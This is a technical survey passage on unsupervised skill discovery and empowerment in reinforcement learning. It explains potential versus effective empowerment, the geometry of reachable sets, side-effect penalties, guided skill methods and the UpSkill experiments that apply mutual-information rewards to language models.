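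METRA can also undervalue states that are hard to enter but easy to leave. Distance on its map is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the shorter of the two journeys. If climbing onto a ledge takes 100 steps and dropping off takes one, the two states can be at most one unit apart on the map, and the reward for the climb is at most 1. Balancing poses have the same problem. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using a distance that depends on direction, though they consider it less serious in their test environments, where most movements are about as quick to reverse. METRA can still learn acrobatics, although its reward doesn't increase with difficulty. Its half-cheetah learned a backflip when it had a fixed set of separate skills.

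Rewarding novelty alone does not solve this either. Park and colleagues found that agents trained only to explore mostly moved chaotically, because a robot with many joints can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. Novelty alone also had the lowest coverage in every row of the table above. LEADS did much better by rewarding rarely visited states only when a particular skill could already reach them. That condition keeps the exploration manageable, but it excludes anything the agent can't yet do.

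An agent needs a reward for distance travelled, or for reaching states at the edge of its current range, if it is to attempt something far away. It also needs a reward that early failures don't wipe out, so that it keeps attempting things it does badly. One candidate is learning progress, which rewards improvement. A clumsy somersault can then earn a reward if it is less clumsy than the last one.

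## Exercising control compared with keeping options open

Every skill-discovery method described so far rewards an agent for using its skills, regardless of the position they leave it in. A skill that ends at the bottom of a pit receives as much reward as one that ends at a crossroads, as long as the discriminator can distinguish them. An agent built to keep its options open would have to compare the two and avoid the pit.

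In a 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, Philippe Capdepuy called the control an agent could have "potential empowerment" and the control it actually exerts "actualized empowerment". *The Geometry of Empowerment*, an October 2026 preprint by Catherine Ji, Vivek Myers, Sergey Levine and Benjamin Eysenbach, uses "effective" instead of "actualized" and works out what each quantity measures. In its example, one hiker climbs to a peak and stays there, with many trails down to choose from, while another uses that choice by setting off down one of them.

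### Potential and effective empowerment

Suppose an agent starts in state s_0, draws a skill z and follows the policy π(a|s,z) until the run stops in some state S_+. In the preprint, a run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, so a γ of 0.95 gives runs of 19 steps on average. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from s_0:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s_0;\pi) = I_{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$$

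Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from there:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I_{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$$

This definition of empowerment takes the maximum over skills that can respond to what happens along the way, whereas the original took it over fixed sequences of actions.

Skill discovery takes the start state as given and changes the policy to raise effective empowerment. As the skills improve, effective empowerment approaches the potential empowerment of s_0, which stays the same throughout because it depends on the environment and the available actions, not on what the agent has learned. An option-preserving agent instead receives potential empowerment as its reward and moves to states where it is high. Its policy has no skill code:

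$$\pi_{\text{pot}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\Big]$$

In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used empowerment to reward agents for actions that enlarge their skill sets. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris cite that paper for this practice in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024), but their own aim is to find the largest skill set in each state. The two aims are connected, because an agent can't move towards states with large skill sets unless it can estimate how large those skill sets are.

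The definition of effective empowerment assumes that the agent draws its skills uniformly, as DIAYN does. With a finite number of skills, this can give the agent less empowerment than it could achieve. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives an example in which one skill always ends in state 2 and the other is equally likely to end in state 1 or state 2. Drawing the two skills equally often yields 0.311 bits, while drawing the unreliable one 40% of the time yields 0.322. This small loss disappears if the skill code is a continuous number, because the policy can assign 40% of the codes to the unreliable behaviour and 60% to the other.

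### A hub with four one-way rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a hub with four doors, each leading to a one-cell room that the agent can't leave. The agent can also stay in the hub. If everything is deterministic and skills run for a fixed number of steps, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places the agent could end up. From the hub there are five possible places, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. From a room there is only one, which gives 0 bits.

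Five skills, one for each place, earn the full 2.32 bits when the agent uses them equally often. By the standard of skill discovery this is a perfect set, yet four of the five skills leave the agent with no control at all. The agent could keep more control by staying in the hub more often, but then its choice of skill would convey less information:

| How the agent picks its skill | Mutual information achieved | Average potential empowerment afterwards |
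|---|---|---|
| All five equally often | 2.32 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Stays half the time, enters each room one time in eight | 2.00 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Always stays | 0 | 2.32 bits |

An agent whose reward at each step is its potential empowerment always stays, so it never takes the other four of its five options. With a γ of 0.95, staying is worth about 46 bits in total, compared with 2.32 for leaving at once. The agent would enter a room only for a task reward of more than 44.

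The conflict arises because the doors are one-way. If they worked in both directions and the agent looked two steps ahead, it could reach all five places from any of them. Potential empowerment would then be 2.32 bits everywhere, and using a skill would not reduce it. If the agent looked only one step ahead, a room would offer two outcomes, or 1 bit, and the agent would still stay in the hub even with two-way doors. The designer's choice of horizon therefore affects how cautious the agent is.

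Agents trained on ordinary rewards can show a similar preference. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, showed that when the reward is uncertain and the environment has certain symmetries, optimal agents tend to prefer actions that keep many options open.

### Keys and doorways

Ji and her co-authors tested option-preserving agents in small grids, where they could estimate potential empowerment closely. For each starting state, they drew hundreds of random rewards, found the best policy for each and treated those policies as candidate skills. They then calculated how often the agent should use each candidate to maximize the mutual information. The candidates can leave out useful skills, so the estimates are lower bounds. They then trained an agent with these estimates as its reward.

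In an empty five-by-five grid, the agent went to the centre. A second grid of the same size had a hallway with a key at the top, and the agent could enter some areas only while carrying the key. It started at the bottom of the hallway, picked up the key and then moved to the centre. Without the key, it would have had less potential empowerment at the centre because it could have reached fewer places.

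The doorway experiment used an eight-by-eight grid with a wall across it. The wall's opening was in the middle in one version and in a corner in the other. When γ was 0.95, potential empowerment was highest at the opening in both versions. When γ was 0.5, so that runs lasted only one step on average, it was still highest at the middle opening, but with the corner opening it was highest near the centre of each half. A corner restricts the agent's next few moves, and at such a short horizon the space beyond the opening adds little to potential empowerment.

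The preprint explains the attraction of doorways by counting how many runs an agent needs to reach a given state. Potential empowerment is the largest average reduction in runs, on a logarithmic scale, that the agent can get by committing to one skill instead of drawing a new one each time. From the hub, reaching a particular room takes five runs on average with random skills and one with the right skill, a reduction of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At a doorway, committing to go left or right also makes a large difference to how soon the agent reaches each side.

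### The radius of the reachable set

The central theorem of *The Geometry of Empowerment* extends the idea of a well-placed state to worlds with chance and continuous space, where counting reachable places no longer works. Any policy that the agent follows from s_0 gives a probability distribution p over the states where it might end up. Call the set of all these distributions P(s_0), the reachable set. Then

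$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Potential empowerment equals the radius of the agent's reachable set. To define this radius, consider an observer who must assign probabilities q to where the agent will end up, without knowing which policy it will follow. The observer chooses q to minimise the largest possible Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from q. This q is the centre of the reachable set, and the divergence of the farthest policy from it is the radius.

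In the hub, the observer's best odds are one in five for each place. If the agent is certain to go to any given room, or certain to stay, the divergence is log₂ 5. From inside a room, the agent can produce only one distribution, which the observer can match exactly, so the radius is 0.

The theorem also shows that in an optimal set, every skill lies on the edge of the reachable set, at the same divergence from the centre. Skill discovery searches for the edge of the set reachable from the agent's starting state, while an option-preserving agent searches for the state whose reachable set has the largest radius. That state is often in the physical middle of a room, but the key experiment shows that the agent may first have to go somewhere else.

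### What options are worth for an unknown task

In 2014 Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani proposed that empowerment gives an agent a motivation that helps with many different goals. To examine this, *The Geometry of Empowerment* calculates how well an agent could do on a task it has never seen. Every state gets an independent random reward with an average of zero, and the agent then picks whichever of its skills earns the most. Let J be the average reward it earns. An agent with only one skill would earn zero on average, so J measures the value of having a choice. The preprint proves that

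$$J(s_0) \;\geq\; \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c\approx 0.8$$

J is therefore at least about half the mutual information, measured in nats. If the theorem treats all states alike, it sets the variance of each reward to the number of states. In the hub example, the five skills achieve 1.61 nats, so J must be at least 0.80. Its actual value is about 2.60, the average of the largest of five random rewards with a variance of 5. The bound becomes looser as the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reliably control increases.

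This partly supports the 2014 proposal, since an agent with a lot of control is guaranteed some benefit on an unknown task. But the state with more potential empowerment isn't always the better place to wait for a task. In the preprint's counterexample, two skills lead reliably from one state to two different outcomes, which gives 1 bit of potential empowerment. From a second state, three skills each target a different outcome. Each skill reaches its target 77% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 12% of the time, which gives only 0.57 bits. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment prefers the first state, even though J is about 0.80 for that state and 0.95 for the second.

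These values depend on the preprint's scaling, which gives the rewards a variance of 3 in the three-outcome case and 2 in the two-outcome case. If both had a variance of 1, the two-outcome state would have a slightly higher J, 0.56 compared with 0.55. But J and mutual information can disagree even when the variances are equal. Three skills that each hit their target 80% of the time would then have a J of 0.59, above the two-outcome state's 0.56, but mutual information of only 0.66 bits.

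The gap can be much larger in continuous space, where an agent could have very high empowerment and gain almost nothing from its choice of skill. Suppose that a million skills each end at a different point within a centimetre of the same spot. With a γ of 0.95, they achieve about 19 bits, and adding more skills raises this without limit. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the rewards of the best and worst skills differ by less than 0.02.

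Discrete worlds can produce the same failure if rewards don't vary independently. The preprint constructs a case in which the skills lead to many distinct states, but the reward varies only in ways that don't distinguish between those states, such as when they all give the same reward. J is then zero, however high the mutual information is.

### What a perfect set of skills leaves out

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved that even a set of skills that truly maximizes mutual information does not, in general, contain the best policy for every reward. This holds however many skill codes the designer provides.

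The reachable set has flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward. The skills that maximize mutual information all lie at corners, so each is best for some such reward. But unless the corners are arranged in a special way, the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the agent would learn at most ten distinct skills, but there could be up to 1,048,576 corners. Extra codes would only duplicate existing skills. In one three-state example, the best set contains only two skills, and using a third would lower the mutual information.

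The same analysis also gives a more favourable result. Suppose that the agent starts a new task from some distribution over states, ρ, and adapts it to the task. An opponent chooses the reward that makes this hardest. The agent's total cost is

$$\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{reward still missed}} \;+\; \underbrace{D_{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)}_{\text{cost of adapting}}$$

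where ρ* is the distribution after adapting and ρ⁺ is the best one possible. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the starting distribution with the lowest worst-case cost is the average over the learned skills. This is the centre of the reachable set, and an agent can produce it by running a skill at random. In the hub, it means ending up in each of the five places equally often.

This guarantee assumes that an agent can adjust its distribution over states directly and exactly. A real algorithm adjusts the weights of a network and has to collect experience to find out how those adjustments change which states the agent visits. The paper calls its model of adaptation idealized, so the result gives a reason to expect skill discovery to help with later tasks but doesn't show how much it would help in practice.

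Both this result and the 2026 lower bound assume that the agent starts its new task in the same state where its skills begin. Practising a skill that ends in a one-way room therefore does not limit the agent on the new task, because it is back in the hub when the task begins. For an agent that has to continue from wherever its last skill ended, these guarantees apply only to the control it still has from there.

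### Goals as skills

Choosing states by their potential empowerment requires an estimate of the largest skill set available in each state. A learned set of skills provides one, but the estimate is too low if the agent has learned poorly. Learning often stalls early, when all the skills end near the starting state and the discriminator can hardly distinguish them. The reward is then low for every skill and doesn't indicate how to separate them.

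In 2021 Jongwook Choi and colleagues pointed out that a familiar kind of training avoids this problem and also maximizes a lower bound on mutual information. In goal-reaching, the agent receives a target state g and earns more the closer it ends to it. If the skill code is the goal itself, this is variational intrinsic control with a discriminator that the designer fixes in advance. The discriminator guesses that the goal was somewhere near the final state s_n, with a normal distribution of width σ:

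$$\log q(g\mid s_n) = -\frac{\|g-s_n\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

With a σ of one metre, a run that misses its goal by three metres loses 4.5 nats, and one that misses by two metres loses 2. The agent therefore gains 2.5 nats by ending a metre closer, even if all its other skills still end in the same place. The drawback is that a person has to choose the range of goals. If it is too narrow, the agent learns fewer skills than it could. If it is too wide, many goals are out of reach, and the skills that aim at them duplicate one another.

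Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Empowerment*, made the range of goals something that the agent learns. The goals fill a box around the agent's current position, and a second policy sets the size and location of the box. The objective is

$$H(Z\mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Z\mid s_0,s_n)\big]$$

A larger box increases the entropy of the goals, but unreachable goals reduce the second term. Doubling the length and width of a two-dimensional box adds 1.39 nats of entropy, so it raises the total only if the average penalty for missing goals grows by less than that. Training alternates between practising goals inside or just outside the box and resizing the box to fit what the agent can now reach.

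*Hierarchical Empowerment* stacks several of these policies to reach farther. The lowest level controls the ant's joints. Each level above it issues a short series of subgoals, which must lie within the box of the level below, so the distance the agent can plan over grows exponentially with the number of levels. An agent with four levels learned to reach goals in a field 800 units on each side, where the longest trips took more than 13 minutes. The paper compares this with a 30 by 30 area that DADS had partly mastered. DIAYN and DADS were also tested on the same tasks in smaller fields, and neither solved them.

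These agents had considerable help. They trained with a simulator that could predict the result of any action, and the designers again chose which coordinates mattered by defining the ant's goals only as positions of its torso. The box also stops expanding if the cells next to it are unreachable, as in a maze, even when there is open space beyond them.

### A discriminator for every candidate

Goal-reaching fails in a different way when the world is too random for the agent to reach any exact state. *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) uses a four-room environment that moves the agent to a random room after every action but preserves its position within the room. The agent can't control which room it is in, so its best skills each aim for a position within whatever room it is in, such as the bottom left. A goal-reaching agent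 treats that position in each room as a separate goal and loses reward for being in the wrong room. In the experiment, this agent learned only to go to corners.

A learned discriminator could in principle recognise these broader skills, but Levy and colleagues found a weakness in how earlier methods use it. Those methods train the discriminator on the agent's current skills and then use it to judge changes to those skills. For example, skill 1 might go left and skill 2 right, with the discriminator 99% sure of each. If the agent swapped the two, they would be just as easy to tell apart, and the true mutual information would still be 1 bit. But the old discriminator would give each correct skill a probability of 1%, for a score of −5.6 bits. A better set of skills can also score badly just because it differs from the current one.

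The Skillset Empowerment method fits a discriminator to each candidate set of skills before scoring it, so the estimated mutual information falls short of the true value only if that discriminator is inaccurate. The agent in effect chooses all the weights of its skill network at once and receives a score for the resulting set of skills, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores one action at a time.

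Because a network has thousands of weights, the method considers small changes to one weight at a time:

1. For each weight, try slightly different values while keeping the others fixed.
2. Train a separate discriminator for that weight, which also receives the value being tried.
3. Train a separate critic, a network that predicts how the mutual information depends on that weight.
4. Use all the critics together to move every weight in the direction that increases the mutual information.

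In the four-room world, this method reached 5.1 nats, or about 164 distinguishable skills, compared with 0.3 nats for goal-reaching and 0.2 for variational intrinsic control. When the agent could also carry an object, the method reached 8.7 nats, or about 6,000 skills, and goal-reaching reached 3.9.

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, added a network that learns which features of an observation matter. They also tested a version of their method with an ordinary discriminator, which isolates the effect of fitting it to each candidate. The figures are in nats:

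| Setting | Discriminator fitted to each candidate | Same method, ordinary discriminator | Variational intrinsic control | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square room, position given | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| Same room with random numbers added | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Room seen as an image | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Room seen as a noisy image | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Crossing hallways, seen as an image | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
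| Room with a pushable object, seen as an image | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

In the square room, 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 skills and 4.1 to about 60. True mutual information can't be negative, so the scores below zero mean the weaker methods' estimates are too low, and the real gaps may be smaller than they look. The column for the same method with an ordinary discriminator is better evidence, and its scores are 2.5 to 4 nats lower in every setting.

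Levy and colleagues use these results to answer a claim they attribute to the group behind METRA, that mutual information can't produce large skill sets in continuous worlds. They blame earlier agents' poor exploration on a loose bound, not on the objective. Their continuous skill codes also encourage exploration. An agent with only four skills can maximize its mutual information by stopping in adjacent cells, but one with an unlimited supply of codes and slightly noisy movements runs out of distinguishable places nearby. It can then raise its mutual information only by spreading out, and the trained agents covered most of the area within reach.

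The experiments don't settle the dispute, because position was almost all that the agents could control. A simulated ant can also take a vast number of distinguishable postures, and Levy and colleagues didn't test whether their method would make it walk. They chose simple worlds partly because the method needs a lot of computation, and partly to make it easy to see whether the skills cover the reachable states.

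The method also needs a simulator, since testing thousands of candidate skill sets in the real world would take too long. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* replaces the simulator with a simpler model, which takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts a short code for the final state instead of the state itself. The objective counts the different codes the skills produce and subtracts a penalty when different codes belong to the same final state. Levy and colleagues report skill sets about as large as those that Skillset Empowerment learns with a simulator. However, because the model works with action sequences fixed in advance, the skills can't correct for chance along the way, an ability that made a large difference on Gregor and colleagues' dangerous grid.

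All these methods estimate how many skills a state offers, but the experiments don't test whether an agent could use the estimates to choose better states. Ji and her co-authors know of no earlier method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous worlds, and their own option-preserving agents ran on grids of at most 64 cells.

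## Who chooses which outcomes are worth controlling

An agent can count distinguishable outcomes only after someone has decided how to describe them. In DADS and *Hierarchical Empowerment*, researchers chose to count only the simulated ant's position. Some newer methods build this choice into the reward, either by specifying which part of the world each skill should change or by adding a separate reward for behaviour that people recognise or need.

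### One variable at a time

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, assume that the state comes as a list of variables, such as the agent's position, whether it is carrying a wrench and whether a cup on the table is upright. Earlier methods treat the whole list as one state. Fetching the wrench and fetching it while knocking over the cup therefore count as two different skills, and both can earn the full reward. A focused skill has a target variable, and a change that it leaves in any other variable is a side effect. The reward is

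$$r = \sum_{i\in V_z}\big[\log q_i(z\mid s_0^i,s_f^i) - \log p(z\mid s_0)\big] - \ell(s_0,s_f)$$

Here V_z is the set of variables that skill z targets. Each variable has its own discriminator q_i, whose only input is that variable's values at the start and end of the run. The sum is the reward from variational intrinsic control, calculated one variable at a time, and ℓ is a penalty for changes to the other variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues made the same modification to DIAYN and to the distance-based method from *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (LSD), so the modification doesn't depend on mutual information.

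In the experiments, the agent had 16 skills with one target each. If it uses them equally often, it receives a reward of log 16, or 2.77 nats, for a perfectly recognisable skill. In the two mutual-information versions, the penalty can reach 10 for each variable that changes, so the agent loses more than it can gain if it destroys a plant on the way to its target. When a skill involves collecting a tool, a change in the agent's own position also counts as a side effect, so the trained agent picks up the tool and walks back to where it started.

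An earlier method called DUSDi also assigns each part of the skill code to one variable. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, reward the mutual information between each part of the code and its own variable, and penalize the mutual information between that part and all the other variables. This discourages skills from having different side effects, but not from having the same ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a robot gripper near a cup of coffee. With two gripper skills that the agent uses equally often, the possibilities are:

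| What the gripper skills do | Information the cup gives about the skill | Average side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knocks over the cup | 0 | 0 |
| Both knock it over | 0 | 1 |
| Only one knocks it over | 1 bit | 0.5 |

DUSDi's penalty is zero in the first two rows and highest in the third, although the agent does less damage in the third than in the second. If one skill can't avoid hitting the cup, the agent can reduce its penalty by hitting the cup with the other skill too.

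Colaço Carr and colleagues compared the methods in three small grid worlds, where each move goes in a wrong direction 10% of the time. The first has four rooms and four tools, and an agent must visit every room to collect them all. They ran the skills in every possible sequence, measured what fraction of the states the agent could reach, and added this up over sequences of different lengths:

| Base method | Original skills | Focused skills |
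|---|---|---|
| Variational intrinsic control | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 |

DUSDi did about as well as the focused methods on this test. The improvement therefore seems to come from assigning skills to tools, which both approaches do, rather than from the penalty on side effects. The designers reserved two skills for each tool.

The other two worlds test the penalty. In one, the agent has to gather resources without trampling three plants. In the other, it has to cross mud to reach treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells behind. Agents with focused skills learned both tasks better than agents with DUSDi skills. They were also the only ones to solve the mud task, though they failed at it without the penalty.

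Colaço Carr and colleagues then left the plants and the muddy cells out of the task reward. The agents with focused skills still avoided the damage, while the others caused it to earn the reward. The researchers describe this avoidance as automatic, but it happened because a person had listed each plant as a variable and penalized changes to it before the task began, not because the agents had worked out that plants matter. If the list had omitted the plants, the agents would not have been penalized for trampling them. The penalty also treats all changes alike, so a skill that watered a wilting plant on its way to a tool could lose reward for it.

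### Guidance from motions, labels and games

A list of variables is less useful for a complicated body, because a person can't easily say which combinations of joint angles matter. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) trained DIAYN and METRA on a simulated human body with 69 degrees of freedom, and neither produced meaningful behaviour. Under METRA, the arms, legs and head moved independently and arbitrarily.

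Rho and colleagues instead start with 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. Before the agent moves at all, they train a network μ that assigns each recording its own direction on a sphere. A skill code z is also a direction on this sphere, and DIAYN's reward becomes

$$r = C + \kappa\,\mu(s)^\top z$$

where C and κ are constants. If z is the direction for a recorded walk, the agent earns the most by passing through states like those in the recording. The formula that DIAYN uses to make skills different now rewards imitation, because the recordings have already fixed what each code means. The agent also practises with random codes, which lead to variations. The recordings included one sidestep, to the right, and the agent learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch at many targets after seeing a punch at one.

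*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses guidance from a person who watches short clips during training and either names the behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. A model learns to predict these labels, and each skill has to produce behaviour in one of the named categories. Part of the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to that category. This has the same form as DIAYN's discriminator reward, except that a person chose the categories.

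Unguided practice seldom produced behaviour worth labelling. In two of the four robot environments, only 15% and 2% of randomly chosen clips received a relevant label. Hussonnois and colleagues simulated most of their labels from the rewards of the tasks on which they later tested the agents, so some of the improvement on those tasks came from using their rewards in training. In a small trial with human feedback, the researchers labelled 400 clips of a simple navigation task themselves in about 20 minutes. The simulated labels disagreed with the human ones 30% of the time.

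A game requires less supervision because its rules specify what counts as winning but not how to win. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, simulated robots box, wrestle, fence or play air hockey against earlier versions of themselves. One policy picks a skill every ten steps and receives only the game's reward. A second policy turns the skill into movements and receives the game's reward plus a small mutual-information bonus. The boxing humanoid learned to walk, punch and raise its arms in a guard.

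To compare these skills with those from DIAYN, DADS and METRA, the paper used a Gemini model to describe a clip of each skill and measured how much the descriptions differed. A clip with no apparent meaning added nothing to the score. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best alternative on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. For the ant, the model was asked whether the behaviour could be useful for some task, which favours a method that trains on one. In a better test, five people, two of them co-authors, controlled the skills directly with buttons. They steered the robots through mazes and pushed a cube to its goal, succeeding at least 84% of the time on each task, although the games had contained no walls or cubes.

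The paper also argues that designers should treat mutual information as a way to assign behaviours to codes, not as a source of behaviours. The behaviours come from random exploration in DIAYN, from the recordings in the motion-based methods, and from the game in this paper. The game also limits what the agent can learn, and the paper acknowledges that boxing is unlikely to teach a robot to handle small objects.

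This claim does not hold in general. Gregor and colleagues' agent learned to push three blocks around a grid with mutual information as its only reward. The grid offered few distinguishable outcomes other than moving the agent or a block, whereas a body with 69 degrees of freedom offers many. An agent that sought many outcomes on the grid therefore had to find the interesting ones. How much guidance an agent needs depends on how many trivially different outcomes it can reach.

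### Skills for a language model

Written answers can differ in a huge number of trivial ways, since two answers can express the same reasoning in entirely different words. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply skill discovery to language models that solve problems with checkable answers. They want a model's repeated attempts to differ, because a user who can check answers needs only one to be right. Training for correctness alone tends to make the attempts alike.

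Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw a code z from 1 to 5 and put the words "Strategy z", with that number, in front of the question x.
2. Have the model write several answers.
3. Score each answer for correctness and for how strongly its wording depends on z.
4. Adjust the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely.

At test time, the model answers once under each code. The reward in step 3 is

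$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \alpha \sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})} - \beta\,\Delta_{KL}$$

Here y_t is the next token (a word or part of one), y_{<t} is the answer so far, and α sets the weight of the mutual-information reward. The last term is an optional penalty for drifting from the original model. The method needs no discriminator, because the language model supplies all the probabilities. If a token has a probability of 0.8 under the current code and 0.2 under each of the other four codes, the average is 0.32 and the mutual-information reward for that token is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

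Shah and colleagues treat the average of this sum as an estimate of mutual information, but it can be much too high. Five codes can carry at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, yet the reward averaged 8.05 in one successful run with an α of 1. Like the formula in DADS, the formula here weights all the codes equally at every step, even after earlier steps have revealed which one is in use. If only one code produces Spanish, every Spanish word can keep adding to the reward, although the first few already identify the code.

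### Distinguishable answers and correct ones

Shah and colleagues measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a model that is right half the time, pass@2 is 0.75. Suppose two codes split the model's answers so that those from one code are right 90% of the time and those from the other 10%. The average is still one half, but with one attempt from each code, pass@2 rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91.

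The proof places the improvement between two limits that both increase with mutual information. The lower limit, which guarantees a gain, requires two assumptions. First, the codes together must produce the same mix of answers as the original model. Second, if a code's answers differ from that mix, its success rate must also differ, by an amount at least proportional to the difference. The second assumption excludes the most worrying case, in which two codes give the same solutions, one in English and the other in Spanish. These codes carry a full bit of mutual information, but if each is right half the time, pass@2 stays at 0.75. The proof therefore connects mutual information with better results only when distinguishable answers also differ in how often they are right.

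The main experiment used 2,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K for training and 500 for testing. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct, followed by pass@5. For the two methods that use correctness, it shows the run with the highest pass@5.

| Training reward | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.4 / 86.0 | 77.0 / 90.4 | 31.2 / 70.4 |
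| Correctness | 58.5 / 89.8 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 36.2 / 75.6 |
| Correctness and mutual information | 64.7 / 93.0 | 78.0 / 94.0 | 20.4 / 60.6 |
| Mutual information | 61.6 / 91.2 | 75.2 / 91.2 | 21.8 / 62.0 |
| Mutual information with a drift penalty | 55.0 / 90.0 | 77.6 / 92.8 | 30.2 / 71.2 |

Shah and colleagues report average pass@5 gains of about 3% for Qwen and Llama with no loss in single-answer accuracy. Qwen improved on both measures, but Llama's result depends on the comparison. Against the best correctness-only run, Llama's pass@5 rose by 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500, while its single-answer accuracy fell by 6.2 points. The larger average gain also includes a comparison with a correctness-only run whose pass@5 was below the original model's. The smallest model got worse on both measures. On a programming test, the Llama model trained with both rewards had a single-answer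 accuracy of 50.6%, down from the original model's 57.3%.

These figures exclude runs in which training collapsed, often because the model learned to write a different kind of gibberish for each code. In one Llama run, accuracy during training dropped to 1.0% while the mutual-information reward averaged 6.35.

In a smaller test, a tiny model received three digits and had to make one of them by combining the other two. With correctness as the only reward, it was right 79.3% of the time whether it had one attempt or five. Adding mutual information raised five-attempt accuracy (pass@5) to 89.7% but cut single-answer accuracy to 39.0%. The codes had specialised in different operations, such as division, so their strategies really did differ. But a correctness-only run from the same starting model, with a drift penalty, reached 90.8% on single answers and 94.0% on pass@5.

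On the word problems, the differences between codes were often superficial. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one code, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. Shah and colleagues print two of Qwen's answers to a laundry problem, and both contain the same divisions, though one uses a letter for the unknown. They tried rewarding differences in meaning instead of wording, but training became unstable.

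The fourth row of the table is the best evidence that mutual information does more than label existing behaviour. Qwen, trained without correctness labels, improved by 8.2 points on single answers and 5.2 on pass@5. It already solved many of these problems, so the new reward may have made good ways of answering more common. The same reward made the smallest model worse, and training collapsed for Qwen and Llama, so Shah and colleagues had to use checkpoints from before the collapse.

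### Motive within supplied outcomes

Outside guidance doesn't rule out competence motivation, since people and monkeys have it without choosing their outcomes from nothing. A child who practises the violin did not invent the instrument or decide which notes are in tune, and her hands and ears limit what she can control and notice. Hussonnois and colleagues cite the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people sort what they see into everyday categories, which for behaviour might be running or kicking a ball. People learn many of these categories from others. Harlow's monkeys took an interest in objects that an experimenter had given them.

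But the violinist also wants to play better. In these methods, mutual information helps to sort behaviour into separate skills, but the reward the designer added, from the game or the answer key, determines which of them are worth improving. In the boxing game, damage grows with the square of the glove's speed, up to a limit, so a punch that lands twice as fast does four times the damage. The mutual-information bonus stays the same if the slower punch was already recognisable. In UpSkill, a code gets more reward for correctness when its answers are right more often, but consistent gibberish can get as large a mutual-information reward as a consistent method of solving problems.

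## Whether these agents have competence motivation

The violinist who wants to play better has competence motivation in one sense of the term, but psychologists use it in several. In 2024 Sebastian Deterding and three co-authors went through the main texts of self-determination theory and found four facets of competence, which, according to *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling*, need not occur together:

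| Facet | What the person notices | The violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | An action has consequences, intended or not | The string makes a sound |
| Skill use | There is a chance to use a skill, or a skill is in use | She has a tune to play, or is playing it |
| Task performance | An intended task goes well, perhaps one that requires a certain level of skill | She plays the tune well |
| Capacity growth | Skills become stronger or more numerous | She plays it better than last week, or learns another |

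Players of very difficult video games, for example, report that they enjoy their own improvement while failing again and again.

In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025), the same four researchers, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, then looked for reinforcement-learning formulas that fit each facet. They matched variational intrinsic control to noticing a chance to use a skill, and DIAYN to noticing that a skill is in use. They matched the other facets to systems that don't reward mutual information, although they also counted variational intrinsic control as a case of growth. They chose the matches by comparing formulas with verbal definitions, and they don't claim to have found the algorithms that people use.

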